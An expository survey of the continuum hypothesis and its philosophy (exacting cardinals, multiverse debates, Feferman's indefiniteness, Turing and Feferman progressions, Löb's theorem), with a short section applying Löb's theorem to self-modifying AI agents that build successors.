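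In *The effects of forcing on exacting and ultraexacting cardinals*, Lücke and Poveda (2026) still list as open whether ZFC rules out an exacting cardinal above an extendible one. This combination would imply that ZFC is consistent with exacting cardinals above every ordinal. They derived that consistency from an axiom called I2, which is weaker than I0, and so removed one possible source of inconsistency. They also proved that an exacting cardinal stays exacting after any forcing that is small compared with it, so exacting cardinals do not settle CH either.

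In November 2026, Jakob, Kaplan and Poveda refuted a different conjecture of Woodin's in *HOD-supercompactness and the optimality of Woodin's HOD dichotomy*. Woodin had predicted that when the next cardinal after certain singular cardinals is different in HOD, the ordinal that is the next cardinal in HOD is always the limit of a countable sequence. They used forcing to build a model in which the shortest sequence with this ordinal as its limit has length ω₁. The HOD Conjecture remains open.

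The HOD Conjecture states that a certain proof exists, so it is an arithmetical statement. If it is true, a long enough search will find the proof. Refuting it means showing that a theory with an extendible cardinal is consistent, which requires assumptions stronger than that theory.

AI systems have begun to find proofs in nearby parts of set theory. *Forcing and cardinal invariants of universally null sets* (2026) contains proofs that its author found and developed with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from an internal model, many with Lean proofs. One result settles a question that had been open for over a century by showing that the Partition Principle does not imply the axiom of choice. The principle states that if a set A maps onto a set B, then there is a one-to-one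 map from B into A. Karagila (2026), in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, complained that the accompanying paper was too badly written for specialists to follow. Neither the work on universally null sets nor the Partition Principle result bears on the HOD Conjecture.

If an exacting cardinal exists, V = Ultimate-L is false, because the axiom implies V = HOD and an exacting cardinal contradicts that. Supporters of V = Ultimate-L would then face the same objection as supporters of V = L, which Scott's theorem shows is incompatible with measurable cardinals. They can reply that exacting cardinals have less support than measurable cardinals, or that ZFC may turn out to rule out exacting cardinals above an extendible cardinal. Aguilera and colleagues argue that exacting and ultraexacting cardinals are natural, because the existence of ultraexacting cardinals is equivalent to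 a reflection principle related to those that characterise many accepted large cardinals.

| Axiom added to ZFC | Size of the continuum | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| V = L | Aleph-1 | Excludes measurable cardinals |
| Standard large cardinal axioms | Not settled | Small forcings preserve the cardinals but change CH |
| Martin's Maximum | Aleph-2 | CH also follows from a plausible idea of maximality |
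| Axiom (*) | Aleph-2 | Makes H(ω₂) unusually simple |
| Freiling's principle for countable sets | At least aleph-2 | Relies on giving a probability to a non-measurable set |
| V = Ultimate-L | Aleph-1 | Excludes exacting cardinals, and the conjecture behind it is unproved |

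## Judging whether an unsettled question has an answer

The candidate axioms lead to different conclusions about CH, and none is generally accepted, so one can ask whether CH is either true or false at all. In 1976 Donald Martin assumed that it is one or the other, but he conceded that the opposite view was hard to attack. He wrote that as long as nobody found a new axiom that decides CH, the case that the concept of set is too unclear to decide it would grow stronger.

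### One universe of sets or many

Gödel believed that the accepted axioms are merely too weak to settle CH. This belief rests on the universe view, which holds that a single universe contains all sets. In his 1947 essay he argued that the continuum problem is the question of how many points there are on a line, and that "how many" has a definite meaning for infinite sets. Cohen drew the opposite conclusion from the independence proofs. On his pluralist view, one may adopt either CH or its negation as an axiom, and neither choice is the correct one. Some philosophers doubt that present research can vindicate Gödel. Shivaram Lingamneni, for example, argues that no programme in set theory promises to decide CH in a genuinely realist way.

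In *The set-theoretic multiverse*, Hamkins defends the multiverse view that there are many concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that all these universes exist in the same sense that Gödel thought a single universe does. His main evidence is the history of set theory, in which researchers have spent decades building models with chosen properties, such as one in which 2^(aleph-n) is aleph-(n+2) for every whole number n. If independence had stayed confined to artificial statements, and natural new principles had settled the few exceptions, he would count that as evidence for a single universe.

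Defenders of the universe view can accept most of these models, because a countable model M and its extension M[G] are both sets in the one universe. The disagreement is about whether the whole universe V also has forcing extensions. Defenders of the universe view say it has none, because V already contains every set and no set in V is generic over V. Hamkins compares this to insisting that −1 has no square root. No real number is a square root of −1, but a complex number is, and mathematicians came to accept the complex numbers once they could represent them as pairs of real numbers. Similarly, V contains names for the sets in V[G], and the forcing relation is definable in V.

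Hamkins acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Pairs of real numbers give an exact copy of the complex numbers, whereas V provably contains no exact copy of V[G]. Someone who believes in one universe can therefore treat talk of V[G] as a convenient way to describe which conditions force which sentences.

Hamkins considers CH settled. In his view, the answer is what set theorists know about how to make CH true or false by forcing, and about which other properties can accompany each outcome. But set theorists who follow Gödel in believing in a single universe of sets know all this too, and they still ask whether CH is true in that universe. Hamkins's answer therefore satisfies only people who already accept the multiverse view.

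### The dream solution

Many set theorists hope for a missing axiom that everyone recognises as true and that settles CH. Hamkins (2012), in *Is the dream solution of the continuum hypothesis attainable?*, calls this the dream solution. Someone would first propose a principle that seems obviously true of sets, and then prove CH or its negation from it. Zermelo did something similar when he used the axiom of choice to prove that every set has a well-ordering. Hamkins argues that such a solution to the continuum problem is no longer possible:

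1. Set theorists have long experience with models of ZFC in which CH is true and with others in which it is false. Both kinds seem to them to be perfectly good universes of sets.
2. Suppose a new principle implies that CH is false. The principle is then false in every model of ZFC in which CH is true.
3. To accept the principle as obvious, set theorists would have to regard all those models as defective, contrary to their experience.
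4. They will instead treat the principle as an interesting strengthening of the negation of CH. The same applies to a principle that implies CH.

The second step of the dream solution therefore undermines the first. Hamkins's example is Freiling's dart argument, which many mathematicians find convincing until they learn that its conclusion is equivalent to the negation of CH. Experienced set theorists reject the argument because they are familiar with non-measurable sets.

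His other example is the powerset size axiom, which states that a smaller set has fewer subsets than a larger one. Mathematicians outside logic often think this is obvious or ask how to prove it. It follows from GCH, so it is consistent with ZFC if ZFC is consistent. Yet set theorists almost never accept it as an axiom, because they know many models where it fails. In Cohen's first model without CH, a set of size aleph-0 and a set of size aleph-1 have equally many subsets. Martin's Maximum has the same consequence, which gives set theorists who favour it a further reason to reject the powerset size axiom.

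According to *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets* (2023), Koellner replied that there never was such a dream. Gödel's extrinsic justifications, for example, do not require an axiom to be obvious. Many set theorists accept projective determinacy on such grounds, even though they know it is false in L. So experience with models where an axiom fails is not always an obstacle to accepting it.

Hamkins also argues that anyone who claims that CH has a particular answer must explain why experience with models where it has the opposite answer is misleading. A defender of the universe view can reply that the experience is accurate but concerns models that are not the whole universe. Whether this reply is enough depends again on whether V itself has forcing extensions.

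### A history in which CH is an axiom

Hamkins (2024), in *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom*, describes how mathematicians might have come to accept CH before they had any experience of forcing. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus with infinitesimals, quantities smaller than every positive real number but greater than zero. They never explained clearly what these were, and George Berkeley mocked them as "the ghosts of departed quantities". Hamkins imagines that Newton and Leibniz had instead placed infinitesimals in a second, larger number system, the hyperreal numbers, with two principles:

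- Infinitesimals fill every conceivable gap between numbers.
- The hyperreal numbers obey the same fundamental laws as the real numbers.

Abraham Robinson showed in the 1960s that calculus can be developed rigorously using infinitesimals. In the imagined history, the hyperreal numbers become as familiar as the real numbers, and around 1900 mathematicians look for axioms that characterise them up to isomorphism, as they did for the other number systems.

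ZFC with CH provides such a characterisation. A real-closed field is an ordered number system with the same first-order algebraic properties as the real numbers. It is countably saturated if, whenever one countable set of its elements lies entirely below another, some element lies strictly between them. Under CH, all countably saturated real-closed fields of the smallest possible size, which is the size of the continuum, are isomorphic. The proof uses CH to list the elements of two such fields in order type ω₁, then matches them one at a time. At each step the next element lies in a gap among those already matched. Only countably many have been matched, so saturation provides an element in the corresponding gap of the other field. After ω₁ steps every element has a partner.

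If CH is false, the lists are longer than ω₁. The matching then reaches steps where uncountably many elements already have partners, and countable saturation no longer guarantees a suitable partner for the next one. Alan Dow showed in 1984 that non-isomorphic fields of this kind exist whenever CH fails. CH is therefore equivalent to the claim that there is exactly one smallest countably saturated real-closed field.

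Mathematicians in the imagined history would therefore accept CH to make sense of "the hyperreal numbers". They would later find models in which CH fails strange, much as many mathematicians now find models in which the axiom of choice fails. Hamkins cites Gödel, who said in 1973 that future mathematicians would find it odd that an exact theory of infinitesimals came 300 years after calculus.

Hamkins discusses a serious difficulty. Jean Esterle's 1977 work shows that ZFC alone singles out one countably saturated real-closed field, which embeds in all the others. Mathematicians in the imagined history could have called this field the hyperreal numbers and done without CH. Hamkins replies that when CH fails, other fields have equally natural properties, so it is unclear which field should count as the hyperreal numbers. The choice does not affect calculus, however, because a first-order statement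 about the real numbers is true in all the hyperreal systems that obey the same laws, or in none of them.

Hamkins thinks the story supports pluralism, because mathematicians with good reasons could have settled on different axioms. Someone who believes in one universe can reply that history affects what people believe about sets but not which sets exist. The story also weakens the argument against a dream solution. If mathematicians would have dismissed models where CH fails as strange had they met the same models in a different order, then the fact that those models seem good now is weak evidence about whether CH has an answer.

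### Feferman's case that CH is indefinite

The logician Solomon Feferman thought that CH is not a definite mathematical problem, but he did not believe in many universes. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, a message to a mailing list, Feferman (1997) wrote that CH would be definite if all the sets of real numbers, and all the functions between them, existed independently of us, which he found completely implausible. He compared set theory to a story. Many statements about the characters in *Hamlet* are true or false, but the play leaves some questions about them open. Mathematical stories are less arbitrary because their characters have so few features, but they too can leave questions open.

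Feferman (2011), in *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a definite mathematical problem?*, developed this into a view he called conceptual structuralism. On this view, mathematics is about structures that people conceive and communicate to each other, and some of these conceptions are clearer than others. The conception of the whole numbers is so clear that every first-order statement about them is true or false, but the conception of all subsets of an infinite set is not that clear. Allowing only subsets that are definable in some specified way, as in L, would make it precise, but it would then no longer be a conception of arbitrary subsets. Feferman concluded that any attempt to make the idea of arbitrary subsets definite violates that idea.

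Feferman also imagined an expert asking for CH to be added to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a million-dollar prize for each. The expert has to explain Woodin cardinals, then why they do not settle CH, and then an unproved conjecture, and the committee passes over CH. Feferman thought this shows that research on CH no longer relies on the ordinary idea of mathematical truth, and that other mathematicians are unlikely to accept the assumptions involved. He did not think it shows that CH is indefinite.

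### A system that does not prove "CH or not CH"

Feferman suggested making the idea precise by using classical logic for what is definite and intuitionistic logic for everything else. Every theory in classical logic proves "CH or not CH", so proving it there doesn't show that CH is definite. A system that mixes the two logics need not prove every sentence of this form, so Feferman called a statement φ formally definite in such a system if the system proves "φ or not φ".

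Rathjen (2014), in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories*, studied a system T of this kind. T treats each set as definite but the universe of all sets as unfinished. Excluded middle therefore holds for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded (ranging over the elements of given sets, as in "for every x in a"), while quantifiers over all sets follow intuitionistic logic. T has a strong choice principle and an axiom that the real numbers form a set, but no general Power Set axiom. It proves every theorem of classical second-order arithmetic, and Zermelo's set theory with choice proves every theorem of T.

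In T, CH is the statement that for every non-empty set x of real numbers, either some function maps the whole numbers onto x or some function maps x onto the real numbers. T does not prove that all sets of real numbers form a set, so the quantifiers "for every set x of real numbers" and "some function" are unbounded. Excluded middle therefore does not automatically apply to CH.

Feferman conjectured that T does not prove "CH or not CH", and Rathjen proved it. The proof uses realizability, a method that extracts a procedure from an intuitionistic proof. A proof of "A or B" yields a procedure that selects A or B and supplies evidence for the one it selects. The procedures run in models L[A], which are built in stages like L except that definitions may also consult a fixed set A. Suppose that T proves "CH or not CH". The same procedure must then give a correct answer in every L[A] when its input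 is the set of real numbers in that model. Rathjen derived a contradiction as follows:

1. Start with a universe in which the continuum has size aleph-2. Choose a set C of ordinals that encodes all its real numbers. L[C] has the same real numbers, and CH is false there, so the procedure must answer "not CH".
2. The procedure reaches this answer by some stage ρ of L[C], so it has consulted C only below ρ.
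3. Use forcing to make CH true without adding real numbers. Choose a set E of ordinals above ρ that encodes enough of the new functions to make CH true in the model L[C ∪ E], which still has the same real numbers.
4. Run the procedure in L[C ∪ E]. Its input is the same, and C ∪ E agrees with C below ρ, so it again answers "not CH". But CH is true in this model, so the answer is wrong.

The theorem does not show that CH lacks an answer, and Rathjen left readers to draw their own conclusions about its status. Adding the full Power Set axiom to T makes the sets of real numbers and the functions that CH mentions elements of given sets, so the quantifiers become bounded. The stronger system then proves "CH or not CH", as Feferman had noted. Whether CH is formally definite therefore depends on whether one treats the collection of all sets of real numbers as finished, which is what Feferman and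 his opponents disagree about.

In *The scope of Feferman's semi-intuitionistic set theories and his second conjecture*, Rathjen (2019) connects different choices about which totalities to accept with earlier schools of thought. Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl accepted only the whole numbers as a finished totality, while Émile Borel's school in the 1920s also accepted the real numbers. Rathjen associates Zermelo with accepting all power sets but not the universe as a whole. Rathjen also proved that, with a stronger choice principle, the formally definite concepts are exactly those definable both by a formula "there is a set such that …" and by a formula "for every set …", with only bounded quantifiers after that. Such concepts are absolute between transitive models. Many statements besides CH fail this test and so are also formally indefinite.

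A message titled *Feferman on inherent vagueness of CH* objects that an intuitionist cannot say that a sentence lacks a truth value, because that would mean the sentence is not true, and hence false. The rules of intuitionistic logic support this objection, since denying "CH or not CH" leads to a contradiction. A consistent T can therefore fail to prove that CH is definite, but it cannot prove that CH is indefinite. Feferman himself called formal definiteness only an initial criterion.

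In *Thoughts on CH 1* (2014), Harvey Friedman broadly agreed with Feferman but preferred to discuss CH in more practical terms. He had no feel for what a "definite mathematical problem" might be apart from the mathematics people actually do.

### Is CH different from other axioms?

Feferman thought that CH may be indefinite while ordinary axioms, such as the axiom that every whole number has a successor, are not. Clarke-Doane, in *What is Absolute Undecidability?*, asks what could justify this difference. One would need a kind of undecidability that CH has and ordinary axioms lack, and that implies indeterminacy. He considers several candidates:

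- CH might be independent of all plausible axioms. But some set theorists find V = L plausible, and it implies CH. To assume that they are wrong is to assume what the argument should prove.
- CH might be independent of the axioms that most experts on the question find plausible. But experts on the foundations of ordinary axioms also disagree about them. Besides, agreement can depend on accidents, such as how many graduate students a set theorist has had, and these seem irrelevant to whether CH has an answer.
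- Perfect reasoners, who know every logical consequence of their beliefs and fully understand the concepts, might still disagree about CH. This would explain why undecidability implies indeterminacy, because it is strange to suppose that even such reasoners could miss a mathematical truth.

Clarke-Doane concludes that no version of the argument shows that CH is indeterminate without also showing that ordinary axioms are. At best, one can argue that typical mathematical claims are indeterminate because they resemble CH. A defender of arithmetic can reply that we can test arithmetical axioms by running programs, but have no comparable test for CH. The defender still has to assume that "finitely many steps" has a definite meaning.

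In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), Clarke-Doane develops a pluralist view on which theories with CH and theories with its negation can both be true of the sets they describe. That leaves the practical question of which concept of set to use, and the answer can vary with the purpose. Hamkins notes that researchers who compare uncountable sizes up to that of the continuum usually assume that CH is false, because under CH these sizes are all equal. Someone proving an arithmetical theorem does not need to choose, because neither CH nor its negation adds any arithmetical theorems to ZFC.

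### How far pluralism can go

The most radical pluralist treats every consistent theory as equally legitimate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Koellner objects that nobody can fully state this view. One example is the theory that adds to Peano arithmetic (PA) the axiom that PA is inconsistent. To show that this theory is consistent, the pluralist uses the second incompleteness theorem and must assume that PA is consistent. The added axiom is therefore false according to the pluralist's own background theory, although the theory containing it is supposed to be as legitimate as any other. The pluralist can respond by treating the background theory as one option among many, but explaining this requires another background theory, and so on without end.

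A more moderate pluralist accepts ZFC and counts a statement as true only if ZFC proves it. Con(ZFC), the statement that ZFC is consistent, then has no truth value, even though the view makes little sense if ZFC is inconsistent. The pluralist can avoid this problem by allowing only models with the ordinary whole numbers, and CH remains indeterminate. But the statement that every projective set is Lebesgue measurable also remains indeterminate, and many set theorists accept it because it follows from large cardinal axioms.

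Woodin formulated the generic multiverse to accommodate this kind of pluralism. It consists of all the universes reachable from a given universe in any number of steps, where each step goes to a forcing extension or from an extension back to a universe it extends. A statement is true if it holds in all of these universes, false if it fails in all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. If there are Woodin cardinals above every ordinal, projective determinacy is true in this sense and CH is indeterminate.

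### Woodin's argument against the generic multiverse

Woodin described the generic multiverse to argue against it. His argument concerns statements equivalent to "every stage V_α has property P", where P can be expressed by a first-order formula. GCH is an example, since it holds exactly when no stage contains a counterexample. Given the Woodin cardinals, a statement of this form is true throughout the generic multiverse exactly when it is valid in Ω-logic.

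Let δ be the least Woodin cardinal, and let H be the collection of sets that have at most δ elements, whose elements have at most δ elements, and so on. Woodin proved that if the Ω Conjecture is true, an algorithm with access to all the multiverse truths about H could determine which statements about every stage V_α are multiverse truths. Truth about the entire universe would then reduce to truth about a small part of it. Such a reduction conflicts with the idea, which also motivates many large cardinal axioms, that the universe is too rich to describe from below. The universe view avoids this problem because Tarski's undefinability theorem rules out any such reduction for a single universe.

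Koellner considers four replies:

- The Ω Conjecture might be indeterminate, like CH. But with these Woodin cardinals, forcing cannot change whether it is true, so it has a definite truth value throughout the generic multiverse.
- The Ω Conjecture might be false. The argument still works if some stage of some universe in the multiverse satisfies ZFC, the assumption about Woodin cardinals and the conjecture. Koellner thinks this very likely, because research on inner models suggests that no large cardinal axiom refutes it.
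- The pluralist could accept that truth reduces to a small part of the universe. Koellner finds this hard to combine with the belief that the large cardinal axioms are simply true.
- The pluralist could grant that some statements about H are true even though they are false in parts of the generic multiverse, and still hold that CH is indeterminate. But forcing can make these statements true or false, just as it can CH, so the pluralist has to explain why CH is different.

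Koellner thinks only the last reply is promising. His case against the others relies on large cardinal axioms and on either a conjecture or a weaker form of it, neither of which anyone has proved. It also applies only to people who define truth as truth in every universe of the generic multiverse. Hamkins does not define truth this way, and he allows that some universes may be preferable to others.

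### A theory of the multiverse

Woodin defined the generic multiverse from outside, starting from a countable transitive model. The set theorist John Steel later gave axioms, called MV, for working inside it. The language of MV has one kind of variable for sets and another for worlds, the universes in the multiverse.

For any set in any world of the multiverse, forcing produces another world with a function that counts it, so every set is countable from the standpoint of the multiverse as a whole. No world has a set containing every real number in the multiverse, because for any set of real numbers, some world contains a list of its members, and Cantor's diagonal argument produces a real number in that world that is not on the list. CH compares the sizes of sets of real numbers with the size of the set of all real numbers. The multiverse as a whole has no set of all real numbers, so one can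 ask whether CH is true in a particular world but not whether it is true of the whole multiverse.

Meadows (2025), in *Internal categoricity and the generic multiverse*, tests MV against Väänänen's argument that two people who combine their languages for set theory must agree about CH. That argument seems to favour a definite answer, while MV was designed for people who doubt there is one. Meadows proves that MV is also internally categorical on one choice of axioms. Under those axioms, two users of MV who combine their languages can prove that their multiverses are isomorphic, so they agree about which worlds make CH true and which make it false. Internal categoricity can therefore secure agreement about a subject without giving CH a single truth value.

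The result also depends on how one writes the axioms. Meadows proves that MV is not internally categorical under another axiomatisation, and notes that PA and ZFC are sensitive in the same way. Two lists of axioms can have the same consequences and still differ in what they prove once their schemas cover a second person's vocabulary. Anyone who uses internal categoricity to argue that CH has an answer therefore has to defend a particular axiomatisation as well as the theory.

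## What an agent's axioms fix about what it can know

Whether or not CH has an answer, someone who reasons only from a consistent ZFC will never prove or refute it. This suggests a more general claim, that a reasoning agent's axioms fix its knowledge. The claim combines several theses:

- An agent's axioms and rules of proof fix what it can prove.
- An agent knows everything that its axioms prove.
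- An agent's axioms fix which statements about its subject are true.
- An agent can never come to know anything that its axioms do not prove.

Axioms and rules fix what an agent can prove from them, because a proof is a finite sequence of steps that the rules allow. Two agents who start from ZFC can in principle prove the same theorems, even if one is much more intelligent than the other.

Whether axioms fix which statements are true depends on the logic. Second-order arithmetic with full semantics fixes every arithmetical truth, but no proof procedure derives them all. An agent's axioms can therefore fix the answer to a question without giving the agent a way to find it.

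### Logical omniscience

A real agent also knows much less than its axioms imply. Lean's axioms already implied the Riemann hypothesis before the November 2026 proof, but nobody knew it.

The standard formal theory of knowledge, which Jaakko Hintikka developed in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, has trouble describing this situation. In this theory, an agent knows a sentence if the sentence is true in every possible world compatible with what the agent knows. Someone who has not looked outside must allow for worlds where it is raining and worlds where it is not, and looking out the window rules out one kind.

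Suppose an agent knows φ, and φ → ψ is a theorem of logic. The theorem is true in every possible world, and φ is true in every world compatible with the agent's knowledge. Then ψ is true in all those compatible worlds too, so the agent knows ψ. By this reasoning, the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* calls this the problem of logical omniscience.

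Hintikka saw that people often fail to notice what follows from their knowledge. He first responded by reinterpreting the logic. On his reading, if someone knows φ and would accept an argument from φ to ψ, it is "indefensible" for them to keep saying that they do not know whether ψ. Roderick Chisholm objected to the word "indefensible" because a person who says this may be telling the truth.

Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that the proposal is either false or trivial. If it concerns arguments that the person would actually accept, it is false, because some proofs contain sentences too long for anyone to read, and an intuitionist rejects some classical proofs. If it concerns any proof at all, it is trivial, because it means only that ψ follows from φ and does not explain why someone who knows φ should count as knowing ψ.

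In 1975 Hintikka instead allowed "impossible possible worlds", which contain contradictions too subtle for the agent to notice. He compared a world to an urn from which one draws objects. Checking a sentence takes one draw for each level of nested quantifiers. In an ordinary world the contents of the urn never change, but in an impossible one they may change after, say, the tenth draw. An agent who considers only sentences that need at most ten draws cannot tell the two worlds apart. If a consequence of what the agent knows needs more draws, it may be false in the impossible world, so the agent need not know it. But the agent still knows every truth of propositional logic, no matter how long, because these need no draws.

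Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's awareness logic keeps Hintikka's possible worlds but distinguishes implicit from explicit knowledge. An agent implicitly knows everything that follows from its knowledge, but explicitly knows only the part it is aware of. In these terms, axioms fix an agent's implicit knowledge, while its explicit knowledge also depends on its computing time, its memory and which proofs it tries.

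### Accepting that a theory is consistent

An agent may also have good reason to accept something that its axioms do not prove. As *Truth and Turing* points out, hardly anyone would work in Peano arithmetic (PA) if they believed it was inconsistent. But if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), the sentence that expresses its consistency.

The usual reason for accepting Con(PA) is that the axioms of PA are true and its rules preserve truth, so PA never proves 0 = 1. PA cannot carry out this argument because, by Tarski's theorem, its language cannot define truth for all its own sentences. Adding a symbol for truth, with suitable axioms and induction for formulas that contain it, turns the argument into a formal proof of Con(PA). The new theory still cannot prove its own consistency.

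Let F be any theory that an agent accepts. The agent can build a sequence of stronger theories:

- F₀ is F.
- Fₙ₊₁ is Fₙ together with Con(Fₙ).
- F_ω combines all of these, F_(ω+1) adds Con(F_ω), and so on through larger ordinals.

Franzén (2004), in *Transfinite Progressions*, notes that the idea of iterating in this way arose as soon as Gödel published his theorem. Alan Turing studied it in his Princeton doctoral thesis, published in 1939. He asked whether, for every program that never halts, some theory in the sequence proves that it never halts. No mechanical procedure can identify all such programs, but Turing hoped that the only step requiring intuition might be recognising that a given expression stands for an ordinal.

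### How Turing's theorem hides the answer

Turing proved that F_(ω+1) is always enough, but only because "F_(ω+1)" does not name a single theory. F_ω has infinitely many axioms, so a sentence about its consistency can refer to them only through a program that lists them. Many programs produce the same list, but consistency sentences that use different programs can have different consequences. Choosing a notation for the ordinal ω amounts to choosing one of these programs.

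Aaronson, in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, gives a short version of the proof. Let M be a program that never halts, and suppose for simplicity that F has finitely many axioms. A program P lists axioms as follows:

1. List the axioms of F.
2. For t = 0, 1, 2, …, check whether M halts within t steps. If it does not, list Con(F_t). If it does, list Con(F_P), where F_P is the theory whose axioms P lists.

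P refers to its own output, which is legitimate because one can always write a program that has access to its own code.

If M halted, F_P would have its own consistency as an axiom, so by the second incompleteness theorem it would be inconsistent. F can prove this implication, so F together with Con(F_P) proves that M never halts.

Since M never halts, P lists the axioms of F and then Con(F₀), Con(F₁), Con(F₂) and so on. These are the axioms of F_ω. Adding Con(F_P) gives a version of F_(ω+1) that proves M never halts.

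The proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* shows that a strange list of F's own axioms works just as well. Let Q list the axioms of F, adding 0 = 1 if M ever halts. Because M never halts, Q lists only the axioms of F. But the statement that Q's list is consistent immediately implies that M never halts.

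Suppose M is the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF. If ZF is consistent, some version of PA_(ω+1) proves Con(ZF), the statement that ZF is consistent, even though PA is far weaker than ZF. The version with a straightforward list of axioms does not, because ZF proves that all of those axioms are true, so if that version proved Con(ZF), ZF would too.

An agent cannot use Turing's construction to find out whether M halts. The agent had reason to accept Con(F_ω) because F and the consistency statements added to it are all true. To apply the same reasoning to F_P, it has to know that P lists only those statements, which means knowing that M never halts. If M does halt, F_P is inconsistent and proves that M never halts anyway. Turing thought that a completeness theorem of this kind had no practical value. It would have allowed a proof of Fermat's last theorem, then an open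 problem, but only by assuming the theorem when choosing the notation.

### Reflection principles and Feferman's theorem

An agent that trusts T can accept more than Con(T), which states only that T does not prove 0 = 1. It can accept the local reflection principle for T, which consists of an axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. Con(T) is the case where φ is 0 = 1.

Turing conjectured that iterating local reflection along suitable notations would prove every true arithmetical statement. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. Every theorem obtained this way already follows from F together with the true statements of the form "this program never halts". To see why, take a reflection axiom for a theory T in the sequence:

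- If T does not prove φ, then a program that searches for a proof of φ never halts. The statement that it never halts implies the axiom.
- If T does prove φ, then φ follows from F and the true non-halting statements, by the same argument for the earlier stages. The axiom follows from φ.

Even with every true non-halting statement added as an axiom, F cannot prove some true statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …".

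Uniform reflection is stronger. For every formula φ(x), it adds the axiom "for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)". PA proves each instance of Goodstein's theorem and also proves that it can prove every instance, so adding uniform reflection for PA yields Goodstein's theorem in a single step.

Feferman proved that iterating uniform reflection, starting from PA, reaches every true arithmetical statement. His original proof is difficult, but Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, found a simpler one:

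1. For any arithmetical statement φ, build a tree whose branches are step-by-step attempts to describe a way for φ to be false. If φ is true, every attempt breaks down after finitely many steps.
2. Turn the tree into a computable ordering L of whole numbers. L is a well-ordering exactly when φ is true.
3. Iterate uniform reflection along L and one step further. The resulting theory proves the principle of induction along L.
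4. Derive φ from this principle.

Here too, the agent has to know that φ is true before it can trust the proof. It has reason to accept the iterated axioms only if it knows that L is a well-ordering, and the claim that L is a well-ordering is equivalent to φ.

Pakhomov and colleagues proved that a surprisingly short ordering, of length ω + 1, is enough for every true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …". Both P = NP and P ≠ NP can be put in this form, so one can write down an ordering for each. Iterating uniform reflection along the right ordering proves the correct answer, but working out which ordering is right means solving P versus NP.

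One might try to avoid such tricks by fixing a single notation for each ordinal in advance. Feferman proved that some sequences of notations give every arithmetical truth. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that none of these sequences has a definition of the form "there is a set of whole numbers such that …", where the remaining quantifiers range over whole numbers, and concludes that the results have limited epistemic significance. With the natural notations logicians use in practice, the number of iterations reflects how strong a theory is.

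### Löb's theorem

Instead of climbing through a sequence of theories, an agent might try to endorse all its own proofs at once. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that this fails. Let T be a theory to which the second incompleteness theorem applies. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ. This follows from the second incompleteness theorem:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Then T with the extra axiom ¬φ proves that T does not prove φ.
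3. T fails to prove φ exactly when T with ¬φ is consistent. So T with ¬φ proves its own consistency.
4. By the second incompleteness theorem, T with ¬φ is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

If T proved the reflection axiom for every sentence, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. A consistent theory proves its own reflection axiom only for sentences it already proves.

An agent that has proved φ in T can still accept φ without any further principle. But it cannot prove in T the general statement that whatever T proves is true. It can add reflection for T as new axioms, but those axioms cover only what T proves, not everything the resulting stronger theory proves.

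### Agents that build successors

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying AI in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it builds an agent similar to itself, which builds another, and so on. The question is how the original agent can trust that the later ones will keep similar goals (LessWrong, *Tiling agents*).

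Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and is considering building a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It cannot predict each of the successor's proofs, so it needs the general principle "if the successor proves in T that an action is safe, then the action is safe". By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given action only if T already proves that the action is safe. The agent would have to check every action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building the successor.

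An agent that uses T with added reflection axioms for T can approve a successor that uses only T. But each generation has to use a weaker theory than the one before, and the agents would eventually run out of the extra axioms they need. Another option is to let the agent build any successor that follows the same rule, without proving that the successor's actions are safe. This gives up the original standard of safety and prevents later agents from adopting a better theory.

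Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe several technical ways around the obstacle. One of them, parametric polymorphism, adds to T a name k for an unspecified whole number. For each formula φ(x), the new theory T_k has the axiom "if k is greater than 0 and T_k proves φ(k), then φ(k − 1)".

Suppose the agent's goal is that nothing goes wrong for the next k steps. The successor takes over after one step and acts only when it has proved in T_k that its next k steps are safe. The axiom lets the original agent conclude that at least k − 1 of those steps are safe. Adding the original agent's first step gives k safe steps, so it can approve a successor that uses the same theory.

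If the axioms of T are true, then all theorems of T_k are true whatever number k stands for, so T_k is consistent. The proof is by induction on k. When k is 0, the new axioms hold trivially. If all the theorems are true when k is n, then the new axioms are true when k is n + 1, and so are all the theorems.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the underlying problem only partly solved. They described their extension to agents that reason with probabilities as very crude.

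Current self-modifying coding agents edit their own code and favour versions that score well on software engineering benchmarks. They do not require a proof before making a change, so Löb's theorem does not limit them, but they also have no guarantee that a change is good. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement.

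### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that the human mind is not a machine. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. In outline, it is as follows:

1. Suppose a machine can prove exactly the arithmetical statements that I can. These statements are the theorems of some theory F whose axioms an algorithm can list.
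2. Everything I can prove is true, so F is consistent.
3. Since F is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true, and F does not prove it.
4. I can follow this reasoning and so establish G. The machine cannot prove G, so it does not match my abilities after all.

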